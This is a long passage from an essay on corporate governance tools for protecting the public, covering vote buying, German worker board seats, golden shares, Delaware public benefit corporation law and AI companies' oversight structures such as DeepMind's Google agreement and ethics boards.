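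Delaware's courts considered vote buying in *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* (2010). Donald Kurz, a director of the marketing company EMAK, belonged to a group trying to replace the board. When the group was a few votes short of a majority, he bought the voting and economic rights to 150,000 shares from a former employee, whose stock grant restricted him from transferring them. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Delaware Court of Chancery Redefines Record Holders, Addresses Vote Buying Claims* explains that the Court of Chancery interpreted vote buying broadly, to include separating economic interests from voting rights. But the court rejected the claim against Kurz. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed, because it saw no evidence of fraud and because the votes and the economic interest "remained aligned", according to Potter Anderson's *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz*. Kurz still lost the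 150,000 votes, since the purchase broke the restrictions in the stock grant. The purchase would probably have been much harder to defend if he had bought only the votes.

Hu and Hamermesh (2024), in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, argue that the separation of votes from economic exposure has since spread from hedge funds to large institutional investors. They write that some of these investors now vote even though their overall economic interest in the company is negative, meaning they gain if its shares fall.

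The charity's special share in the worked example is an empty vote by design. Unlike Perry's position, it appears openly in the charter, so people who buy the ordinary shares can find out about it and pay less for them if they object. Even critics of decoupling accept that it sometimes makes sense, as in the 2007 article *Hedge funds, insiders, and the decoupling of economic and voting ownership*. But openness does not remove the worry that the charity loses no money when it makes mistakes.

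### Harm larger than the company

The main reply to Easterbrook and Fischel is that limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, so shareholders gain from good decisions but do not bear the full cost of disastrous ones. The difference is small for most companies, but it can reverse Easterbrook and Fischel's conclusion when a company could do damage worth many times its own value.

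A hypothetical company worth $1.5 trillion is deciding whether to release a product. The release has a 99% chance of earning $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. If the harm occurs, the company pays everything it has to the victims and its shares become worthless.

| | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Gain $50 billion | Lose $1.5 trillion | Gain $34.5 billion |
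| Everyone else | No change | Lose $8.5 trillion | Lose $85 billion |
| Society as a whole | Gain $50 billion | Lose $10 trillion | Lose $50.5 billion |

Shareholders expect to gain $49.5 billion from the likely outcome (99% of $50 billion) and to lose $15 billion from the unlikely one (1% of $1.5 trillion), so they should vote for the release even if they are well informed and weigh the risk carefully. Society's expected loss from a disaster is $100 billion (1% of $10 trillion), which exceeds the expected gain by $50.5 billion. Better lawsuits would not solve the problem, because even if a court held the company responsible for all $10 trillion, it could not collect more than the company and its insurers have.

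With these figures, shareholders gain on average if the chance of disaster is below about 3.2%, but society gains only if it is below about 0.5%. Between those two values, shareholders who vote in their own financial interest make the wrong decision for society.

Two changes to the example narrow the gap. First, customers often get more value from a product than they pay for it, which the table leaves out. If a successful release were worth an extra $51 billion to customers, society would roughly break even. Second, the shareholders may also own shares in other companies. Suppose $4 trillion of the harm falls on the rest of the stock market. A fund that owns 1% of every company expects to gain $345 million from its shares in this one and lose $400 million on the others, so it should oppose the release. But as the *McRitchie* ruling confirmed, directors owe such a fund loyalty only as a shareholder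 in their own company.

The example does not show that people without shares would decide better. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, the release would leave society about $40 billion better off. A charity would lose no money by blocking it out of excessive caution, or by approving a dangerous release because it had not read the engineers' report. Nobody knows the true probability, so the decision depends heavily on who estimates it and how hard they work at it. Shareholders have a financial reason to estimate their own losses accurately. An outsider with votes needs some other reason, such as a legal duty, a reputation or commitment to the cause.

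### Workers on German boards

The longest experiment with votes for people who own no shares is German codetermination, which gives workers seats on company boards. German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them and often has to approve large investments. Workers elect some of the supervisory board's members, who have the same rights as the members shareholders elect.

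| Law | Companies covered | Workers' seats | How a vote can go against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Coal, mining and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | Half | A neutral member breaks ties |
| 1952 | Other corporations with more than 500 employees, and until 1994 new stock corporations of almost any size | One third | Shareholders' members have a majority |
| 1976 | Companies outside coal, mining and steel with more than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair breaks ties |

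The 1976 law gives the shareholders' side slightly more power than the workers' side, although each has half the seats. If the board cannot choose a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' members choose one. If a vote on a board of 20 splits ten to ten and the repeat vote does too, the chair gets a second vote. The shareholders' side therefore wins any dispute in which its members vote together. One of the workers' seats also goes to a representative of managerial staff, who might not vote with the other workers' members.

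The main strength of this system for people without shares is that it is compulsory. A German company cannot amend its charter to remove workers from its board, whereas a Delaware company with the right votes could amend its charter to remove a special share. An older stock corporation cannot avoid the requirement by dissolving and forming again as a new company.

The effect of worker directors is hard to measure because companies that have them tend to be larger than those that don't. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) addresses this by comparing German companies incorporated before and after a change in the law. In 1994 the government wanted to abolish the one-third rule for stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. A last-minute compromise exempted companies that incorporated on or after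 10 August 1994 and kept the rule permanently for older ones. Two companies started a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades. Among small listed companies, workers held 29.9% of the seats in the older ones and 3% in the newer ones.

The researchers used wage records from Germany's social security system to compare stock corporations incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those incorporated in the two years after. They also tracked limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to check that age alone did not explain any difference. Companies had not delayed incorporation to avoid worker directors, and about half of each group were still in business after 20 years.

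Worker directors made no measurable difference to pay. Estimates of their effect on average wages ranged from a 1.2% decrease to a 2.5% increase, none statistically distinguishable from zero. After allowing for differences between workers, the researchers ruled out a wage premium above about 4%. By contrast, comparisons in the United States usually find that union workers earn 10% to 20% more than non-union workers. Workers with board representation also did not receive a larger share of what their companies produced.

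Investment did not fall either, although the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers with control rights would end up "eating it up", turning the company's assets into income for themselves. The estimates imply that companies with worker directors had roughly 55% to 80% more buildings, machinery and other fixed assets per worker. These estimates are imprecise, and they are better evidence against a large fall in investment than for a rise of that size.

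Most of the companies were small, and the study compared workers holding a third of the seats with workers holding none, so it cannot show what a majority would do. Older research by Jan Svejnar, which Jäger and colleagues cite, offers a hint. He linked the 1951 law, the only one that gave workers real parity, to wages about 6% higher in iron, steel and mining. But he used industry averages, which could reflect other changes in those industries.

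Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report small positive effects on wages from a Finnish law of 1991 and similar results from France. They give several reasons why the effects are modest. Worker directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workplaces also consult workers informally, and unions and labour laws may already deal with the problems that board seats could solve. They warn against assuming that the results would carry over to the United States.

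Even so, a minority seat has some value. Worker directors see the board's papers, and most supervisory board decisions are unanimous, which suggests that the two sides often settle their differences before the vote. But the seats do not give the public a representative, and workers' interests overlap with those of shareholders whenever jobs depend on sales. Volkswagen had ten worker representatives on its board of 20, along with two members from the state of Lower Saxony, while it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. It is unclear what those members knew, but the public had no seat of its own despite its exposure to the fumes.

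### American laws that let directors consider other people

American states tried to protect the same groups without giving them votes. In the 1980s investors bought many companies against the wishes of their managers, often to cut costs or sell off parts of the business. In December 1983 Pennsylvania's legislators debated a bill that would let directors weigh the interests of workers, customers, suppliers and local communities when they responded to a bid. One supporter admitted that it was "big business legislation" but argued that his constituents worked in those businesses' factories. Unions supported such bills, and most states, though not Delaware, eventually passed a law of this kind, known as a constituency statute.

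These statutes protect directors rather than the people they mention. They provide that directors "may" consider workers or communities, so a director who ignores those groups breaks no duty. A laid-off worker therefore has nothing to sue over and, under the earlier court rulings, has no standing to enforce directors' duties anyway. Georgia's law explicitly denies giving any group "any right to be considered". From 1990 to 2010, Connecticut's law provided that directors "shall" consider other groups, but it didn't specify how much weight to give them, so a board could have complied by briefly discussing layoffs before approving them.

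*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined whether directors used this freedom. It covered every sale of a public company to a private equity firm between 2000 and 2019 that was worth at least $50 million and fell under one of the compulsory constituency statutes, a total of 110 deals in 17 states. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong reasons to cut costs. One study it cites found that employment at public companies fell 13% in the two years after such a purchase, relative to similar companies. Directors who cared about workers would have had good reason to ask for protections for them in these deals.

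Negotiations with the eventual buyer typically took about six months, and in 78% of the deals the target got a better price. On average, shareholders received 30% more than the previous market price. The median executive team made $13 million on its own shares and another $8 million in payments such as severance and cashed-out stock awards. In 42% of the deals, companies changed their executives' pay arrangements in connection with the sale.

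Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020), summarising an earlier draft that covered 105 deals, reported that the sellers negotiated no limit on layoffs in 95% of them. In the few deals that had a limit, the contract barred workers from enforcing it. A few buyers made vague promises to keep a headquarters in place or continue local donations, which the communities could not enforce either. Six of the ten largest deals led to layoffs, a move of headquarters or both. The food company Heinz announced 600 job cuts two months after its sale in 2013, including 350 in Pittsburgh, its home city.

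The paper attributes this to incentives. Executives own shares, their pay rises with the share price, and only shareholders can replace directors. Executives and directors have no comparable incentive to protect workers after the sale. The paper finds other explanations less convincing, including uncertainty about what the statutes allowed and fear that courts would follow *Revlon*.

Their evidence includes only completed sales, so it misses any boards that used the statutes to turn down buyers who would have hurt workers. The authors reply that a board with such concerns could usually have sold the company with protections attached, so some of the completed deals should contain them. That is reasonable, but it does not cover buyers who refused any conditions. The statutes may also have had more effect in hostile takeovers, where defending workers and defending the managers' own jobs led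 to the same decision.

### Golden shares

Governments have sometimes kept a veto in companies they sold by holding a golden share, a single share, usually with little or no economic value, that lets its holder block certain decisions. The golden share is the closest precedent for the charity's special share, but most golden shares protect against particular changes and do not elect a majority of the board.

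The British government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s to stop foreign or hostile buyers from taking them over. These shares protected a company only as long as ministers wanted them to. The government's share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to prevent anyone from owning more than 15% of the company until the end of 1990. In October 1989, with Ford and General Motors both interested, the government gave up this protection, and Ford bought the company. Neither Jaguar's workers nor any other citizens could have forced ministers to keep the share.

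The European Court of Justice later limited these arrangements. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA, because the share discouraged investors from other countries and so restricted the free movement of capital. A year earlier, it had accepted Belgium's veto powers over a gas company and the national pipeline operator. Those powers covered only specific decisions about essential infrastructure, and companies could challenge their use in court. A veto is therefore easier to defend if it is narrow and has stated grounds.

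The United States took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company for about $15 billion. The government paid nothing for the share and receives no dividends. The president can appoint one independent director, and U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad or, for a number of years, close certain plants. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Granite City works in Illinois after the commerce secretary objected, according to press reports. The government thus changed a business decision with no money of its own at stake, but this does not show whether keeping the works running served the public. The company's owners bore the cost and had no say in the government's choice.

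### Foundations that own companies

Foundations control several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. These foundations have no owners. Each is run by a board according to a written purpose and supervised by a public authority, so enforcement does not depend on a shareholder suing.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company it owns, has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but about 77% of the votes, because its class of shares carries ten times as many votes per share as the publicly traded class. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell its high-vote shares. Its purposes are to provide a stable basis for the companies in the group and to fund scientific and humanitarian work, largely from the companies' dividends.

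In 2025 the foundation used its power to change the company's leadership. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak the year before. In May the company announced that its chief executive would leave, citing the foundation's wishes among the reasons. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would step down because they and the foundation could not agree on who should sit on the board. They had wanted to add new members gradually, while the foundation wanted a faster and wider change. On 14 November a special shareholders' meeting, where the foundation's 77% of the votes guaranteed the result, elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to lead the board.

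The foundation used its power because it thought the board had been too slow to respond to the American market. The episode shows that a body with a charitable purpose can replace a board within weeks, but we can't infer from it whether such a body would stop a profitable product to protect the public, because the foundation's wishes matched the company's commercial interests.

Equity makes the two more likely to coincide. In the example of the $1.5 trillion company, a foundation with 28% of the stock would expect to gain about $9.7 billion from the dangerous release. That money would pay for research and grants, so the foundation could defend voting for the release on charitable as well as financial grounds. Trustees who hold votes without equity, like those who elect most of Anthropic's board, would not have this reason to approve it. They also would not bear 28% of the loss, as the foundation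 would, if they stopped a safe and valuable product by mistake.

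## Public benefit corporations: a duty to the public that only shareholders enforce, from 2010

Trustees or a charity can elect most of a Delaware company's directors, but in an ordinary corporation those directors must still work for the shareholders' financial benefit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can sell shares and pay dividends, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company.

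Maryland passed the first American benefit corporation law in 2010, after a campaign by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies on their social and environmental practices. The law required a benefit corporation to aim for a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole, measured against a standard set by a third party. Delaware's 2013 law is looser, since each company chooses its own benefit and need not use an outside standard. Companies certified by B Lab call themselves B Corps, but a public benefit corporation does not need this private certification, which gives no one a claim in court.

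### What the Delaware sections require

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter runs from section 361 to section 368. Under sections 361 and 368, the ordinary corporate rules apply to PBCs except where the subchapter changes them, and the subchapter does not alter the law for other companies. The rules described above on classes of stock, mergers and contracts with investors therefore apply to Anthropic too. Section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, and section 364 requires a PBC's stock certificates to disclose its status.

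Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Founders can define the benefit broadly or narrowly. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the eyewear company Warby Parker promises to provide products and services that promote vision and eye health. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". A board could cite that phrase to justify holding a model back, or releasing it before a less careful rival releases its own.

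Section 365(a) requires directors to balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't set weights for them. Suppose an AI company could earn $3 billion by selling a model that its safety staff think criminals will misuse. Directors of a PBC can refuse to sell and write in the minutes that this will permanently cost shareholders money. Henry Ford lost his case because he was similarly frank. The directors can also decide to sell, provided they have weighed the misuse.

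Under Section 365(b), a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone the model harms therefore cannot sue the directors for failing to balance the required interests. These sections also give the state's attorney general no role in enforcement.

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement every two years that gives the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about progress under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board picks both the objectives and the standards. An AI company whose objective was to test every model for dangerous abilities before release could truthfully report complete success without revealing the results. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get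 outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it, and, as CNA notes, the law does not require an independent audit.

### Joining and leaving

Delaware at first made it hard for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation. The 2013 act required the approval of 90% of each class of the company's stock, which legislators cut to two thirds in 2015. Giving up the status also took a two-thirds vote. Shareholders who objected to a conversion had an appraisal right, meaning they could have a court set the fair value of their shares and make the company pay it. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) records that the state removed both the special vote and the appraisal right in 2020.

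The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies both to becoming a PBC and to giving up that status. Once the board proposes either change, 501 votes out of 1,000 can approve it. A merger into an ordinary company can also end PBC status. Legislators lowered the threshold to attract more companies, and that probably helped, but it also weakened the promise a PBC makes to anyone relying on it. Founders who want the status to last have to write a higher vote, or some outside body's consent, into the charter.

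Elon Musk's AI company xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. The company had made no public announcement, and Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but in any state a company with a few friendly shareholders can agree on such a change in private and file a form. The people the benefit was meant to help have no vote and may not find out for a year.

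### Who can sue

Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the dollar threshold applies once the company is worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, so a $2 million stake takes 24,097 shares. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, which carries a Reuters report, puts the company's value at that price at about $1.1 trillion, excluding stock options and similar securities. The statute counts only outstanding shares, so two per cent of the company is about $22 billion, or roughly 265 million shares.

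| Company | 2% of its stock | What plaintiffs must own |
|---|---|---|
| A listed PBC worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic at $83 a share, listed | About $22 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic at the same value, if it had stayed private | About $22 billion | About $22 billion |

The listing therefore cut the stake needed to sue about 11,000-fold. Before it, only the largest investors and perhaps some founders could have met the threshold. Now 241 people with 100 shares each could meet it together, and so could a university endowment or a charity that cares about AI safety. The number of shares needed depends on the share price, so at $50 a share the plaintiffs would need 40,000. They have to meet the threshold only on the day they file.

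Section 327 also requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock when the board made the decision they are challenging. An organisation that buys 24,097 shares the morning after a dangerous release therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over it. The threshold depends on how many shares the plaintiffs hold, regardless of their power to elect directors. If the invented company in the earlier worked example were a private PBC, the charity that elects three of its five directors would hold only one of its 1,001 shares. Holders of 20 ordinary shares would have to join the charity before it could enforce the balancing duty in court.

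Section 367 covers only suits over balancing, so someone with a few shares can still bring an oversight claim like the one Boeing's shareholders brought, or ask to inspect the minutes for a proper purpose.

### What the plaintiff would have to prove

Delaware had no direct case law on PBCs until 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued that first decision on 29 July, in a dispute over MPower, a PBC that lends to international students.

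Early in 2025 MPower was about to breach a loan condition requiring it to hold $17 million in cash. Two of its lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, offered new money. They already owned 25.5% of the stock, and in return they wanted the right to turn nearly $109 million of debt into shares, which would raise their stake to almost 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round in 2021. The board handed the decision to a committee of three directors with no interest in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for other offers. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and asked for a shareholder vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a vote, and shareholders who owned nearly 30% of the stock sued.

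In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed the case under the safe harbour in section 365(b). Under it, a director satisfies the fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs have to allege facts showing that one of these conditions was not met.

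The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested. On whether it was informed, they challenged only its search for a better price. Cook answered that price concerns just one of the three interests, and that plaintiffs must allege a failure to become informed "as to the three interests". Gibson Dunn reads this as requiring a failure on all three. If that reading holds, a board that studied the price carefully but never asked about the public might still count as informed, which would make the duty nearly useless to anyone suing on the public's behalf. Cook did not need to go that far, because these plaintiffs had alleged nothing about the other two interests, and a later judge could require reasonable care on each interest.

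The last condition is harder still. Cook treated it as the old test for corporate waste, under which the company must have received essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower had received money it urgently needed. This test can catch a board that gives the company's assets away, but it is badly suited to a board that releases a harmful and very profitable AI model, because the company receives a great deal in return. The statute could be read more broadly, since no person of sound judgment would approve a release that was likely to kill thousands of people, but a plaintiff would be asking the court to adopt a new reading.

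The committee also did not have to show that it had balanced competing interests. The plaintiffs first raised this failure in a brief filed after their complaint. Cook held that the argument came too late and rested on no specific facts, and he noted that they could have requested the company's records before suing. The directors therefore won the first PBC case without producing any documents about the students MPower exists to help, though neither side had made the students an issue. Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into a ruling on a thin complaint that conceded a lot, and that seems right. A plaintiff who first obtained minutes showing that directors never discussed the public benefit would have a much stronger case.

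A plaintiff might also allege a conflict of interest, which would defeat the safe harbour. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself create a conflict in a balancing decision unless it would do so in an ordinary company. This rules out the obvious allegation against an AI company's directors, that those who own stock get richer if the company puts revenue first. The plaintiff would need something more specific, such as a director who also owned part of the customer buying the model.

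Even a plaintiff who got past all this and won would be unlikely to win damages. Charter clauses that excuse directors from damages don't cover bad faith or disloyalty, but under section 365(c) a failure to balance counts as neither if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company, which may have lost nothing from a profitable release. The court would more likely declare that the board broke its duty, or order it to stop until it has weighed all three interests. The board could then weigh them and reach the same decision. An order could also come too late, because nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. MPower's shareholders asked for a fast hearing in August 2025, but the court refused and ruled almost a year later.

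Section 365(c) lets a charter strengthen the duty by treating a failure to balance the required interests as bad faith, which would expose directors to personal liability. Few founders have an obvious reason to choose this, and it would make good directors harder to recruit. OpenAI's charter instead makes the company's mission the only thing the board may consider on safety and security questions.

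### PBCs on the stock market

Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave legal uncertainty as one of its reasons for not converting to a PBC in 2017, according to CNA.

Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC), in February 2021. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Its annual sales grew from about $1.5 billion to about $2.7 billion over the next four years. Lemonade, an insurer that gives part of its income to charities its customers choose, was already a PBC when it listed in July 2020 at $29 a share. Its share price passed $160 within months, fell below $15 by 2023 and was above $29 again by 2025. Shares in Warby Parker, another PBC, closed their first day of trading in September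 2021 at about $54 and had lost more than two thirds of that value by 2023.

None of this can be attributed to the legal form. Shares in young, fast-growing companies fell across the market in 2022 as interest rates rose, and three companies are too few to separate one cause from another. Their public benefits have also rarely conflicted with their revenue. Warby Parker improves people's eyesight by selling them glasses, and Veeva's stated benefit is largely to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs. These companies show that investors will buy PBC shares, but they provide little evidence of what happens when the benefit is expensive.

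Anthropic's buyers had more explicit notice. Its filing warned that the board might not resolve conflicts among the three interests in the shareholders' favour, as CNA reports, yet the shares sold above the initial range of $70 to $78. Investors evidently did not demand a discount big enough to prevent the offering. They may have thought the risk was remote, or that safety would be profitable.

### The Twitter test

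Critics of the form say that it allows directors to protect the public but never requires them to. Judging by the statute and Cook's ruling, they are right. Defenders answer that the permission is useful because some directors want to do the right thing and ordinary corporate law gets in their way, especially in a takeover. The 2022 sale of Twitter is a good test of the defenders' argument, although Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation.

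In April 2022 Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share in cash, about $44 billion in total and 38% above the share price before he disclosed his stake. The board adopted a poison pill to hold him off, then accepted on 25 April. Musk tried to back out in July, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, which he did in October. Within weeks he had dismissed about half the staff, including many who worked on removing abuse and misinformation. Many people had predicted something like this, but the board had little room to act on such predictions because this was a cash sale and *Revlon* applied.

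Cook held that *Revlon*'s duty to maximise the price does not bind a PBC's directors. If Twitter had been a PBC whose stated benefit was healthy public debate, its directors could have rejected Musk's offer, and its premium of about $12 billion, because they thought he would damage that debate. They could also have accepted $50 a share from a buyer who promised to keep the moderation staff. The safe harbour should have protected either choice if the directors had informed themselves and had no personal stake. Cook left open whether a court would still apply some form of enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the balancing was reasonable. Wachtell Lipton (2026) accordingly describes the status as "not a free pass" and advises boards to keep a clear record that they considered each interest.

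The same safe harbour would have protected the directors if they had sold to Musk. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could have sued to protect public debate, but would have had to argue that no sensible person would accept a 38% premium. The corporate form would not have changed the directors' own reasons for selling either, since most of them held stock that Musk was offering to buy at a good price. Directors in states with constituency statutes had a similar freedom to protect workers when they sold to private equity firms, but Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita found that they almost never used it.

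The PBC form therefore adds only a narrow power. An ordinary board can already hold back a product for safety if it honestly believes that doing so will benefit shareholders in the long run. A PBC board doesn't need that reason. The difference matters most in a sale, because the shareholders won't share in the company's later gains. The form's defenders are right about that case, and it could be important for an AI developer if a richer and less careful company offered to buy it.

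Even then, the directors would have had this freedom only while they kept their seats. If they had turned down Musk's offer on principle and lost shareholders $12 billion, the shareholders could have voted them out. Twitter's board was staggered, so replacing a majority would have taken more than one annual meeting, but the new majority could then have accepted the offer or proposed an amendment ending the company's PBC status, which the same shareholders could have approved.

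## First attempts in AI: DeepMind and OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2014 to 2023

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but the shareholders can then replace them. The founders of two AI developers tried to keep that power away from investors. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google and relied on a contract to limit what Google could do with their technology. OpenAI's founders first set up OpenAI as a charity with no shareholders.

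### DeepMind's agreement with Google

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. One source familiar with the agreement said it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind built, and another said all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so this account relies on unnamed sources.

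Outsiders had no way to check whether Google was keeping its agreement. After the sale, the Guardian asked both companies about the board several times and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a co-founder, said that the board had met but was "an internal board" and its business was confidential.

Better drafting of the panel's powers could not have fixed another weakness in the agreement. After the sale, Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and could replace its directors, so if only DeepMind had rights under the contract, Google could in effect choose whether anyone enforced it. Google would have found it harder to ignore rights held by the founders personally or by an independent trust.

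The agreement covered a technology that did not exist yet. It gave the panel no obvious say over DeepMind's ordinary products, and Google soon took over some of them. DeepMind had set up a health division in 2016, with its own panel of independent reviewers because the work involved hospital patients' records. In November 2018 Google created its own health division. Days later DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would move there, and the health panel came to an end.

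According to Hodson, Hassabis's real leverage was the loyalty of his researchers, whom Google did not want to lose to Facebook or Apple. Google's leverage was its funding of DeepMind, which spent £200 million on staff in 2017 and lost £282 million.

The founders wanted something firmer than the agreement and spent years negotiating for it. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had asked for a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The Verge pointed out that Google was covering DeepMind's losses and wanted a return on its research. Two years later Google merged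 DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort not to fall behind in the AI race.

Timing explains much of this failure. In 2013 DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, so its founders could have made a separate legal structure a condition of the sale. By 2021 they were asking Google to give up control of a company it had owned for seven years.

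### Advice, contracts and votes

Google's other experiment with outside oversight lasted nine days. On 26 March, senior Google executive Kent Walker announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that eight outside experts would meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition and fairness. He described their role as providing "diverse perspectives". The announcement gave them no right to see documents or delay a product.

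Within a week one member had declined the invitation, as BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported. Staff objected to another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders had signed a petition for her removal. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met. Google's employees had no formal say in the matter, but they influenced the company more in a week than the council's terms would have allowed its members to in a year.

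Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted three years. Its 11 members met formally twice a year and received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. Nine of the 11 resigned publicly, and the company paused the project within days, but the resignations left Axon without a functioning ethics board.

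Advisers, parties to a contract and directors have very different remedies when a company's managers ignore them.

| Kind of power | Examples | What its holders can do if managers ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Google's 2019 council, Axon's ethics board | Resign or complain in public |
| Contractual rights | Meta's Oversight Board; DeepMind's Ethics Board, as reported | Go to court, if someone independent of the company has the right to sue |
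| Board power | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Dismiss the chief executive |

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a purpose trust, which runs a separate company that hires the board's members. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe it as the only ethics board able to make binding decisions. Their paper divides the design of such a board into five choices:

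- its responsibilities, which might include reviewing model releases or advising the company's directors
- its legal structure, either inside the company or as a separate body with a contract
- its membership, including who appoints and removes people
- its decision-making, and whether its decisions bind the company
- its resources, meaning money, information and access to outside experts

Whether a board's decisions can bind the company depends largely on its legal structure. An internal board can get information more easily, but managers can disband it and it cannot enforce anything. An external board can have enforceable rights under a contract, though the company decides how much to tell it and could delay or bury important documents. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real power, because it would mean giving up control. They also caution that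 such a board cannot force a company to comply, since the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract. To protect a board's independence, they recommend that nobody be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions and that the company fund the board indirectly, as Meta does.

According to the paper, an ethics board without binding powers can still apply pressure by publishing its advice or resigning, and employees who side with it against the company can help by threatening in an open letter to leave. The paper mentions only as an idea for further research that an ethics board might appoint some of the company's directors.

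The same gap appears in a survey from that spring. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at such companies. Three of the statements concerned boards of directors. Among those who rated each statement, 30 of 37 agreed that companies should have a board risk committee, 31 of 38 that they should run rigorous background checks on directors and senior staff, and 44 of 51 that they should have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board.

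None of the survey's 50 statements covered who should elect the directors or whose interests they should serve. When invited to suggest missing practices, one respondent proposed an independent board with a mandate to put society's benefit above profit, and another wanted companies to protect themselves against lawsuits for giving up profit. The high agreement on committees and audits therefore doesn't show that experts agreed on who should have the final say.

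### A charity without shareholders

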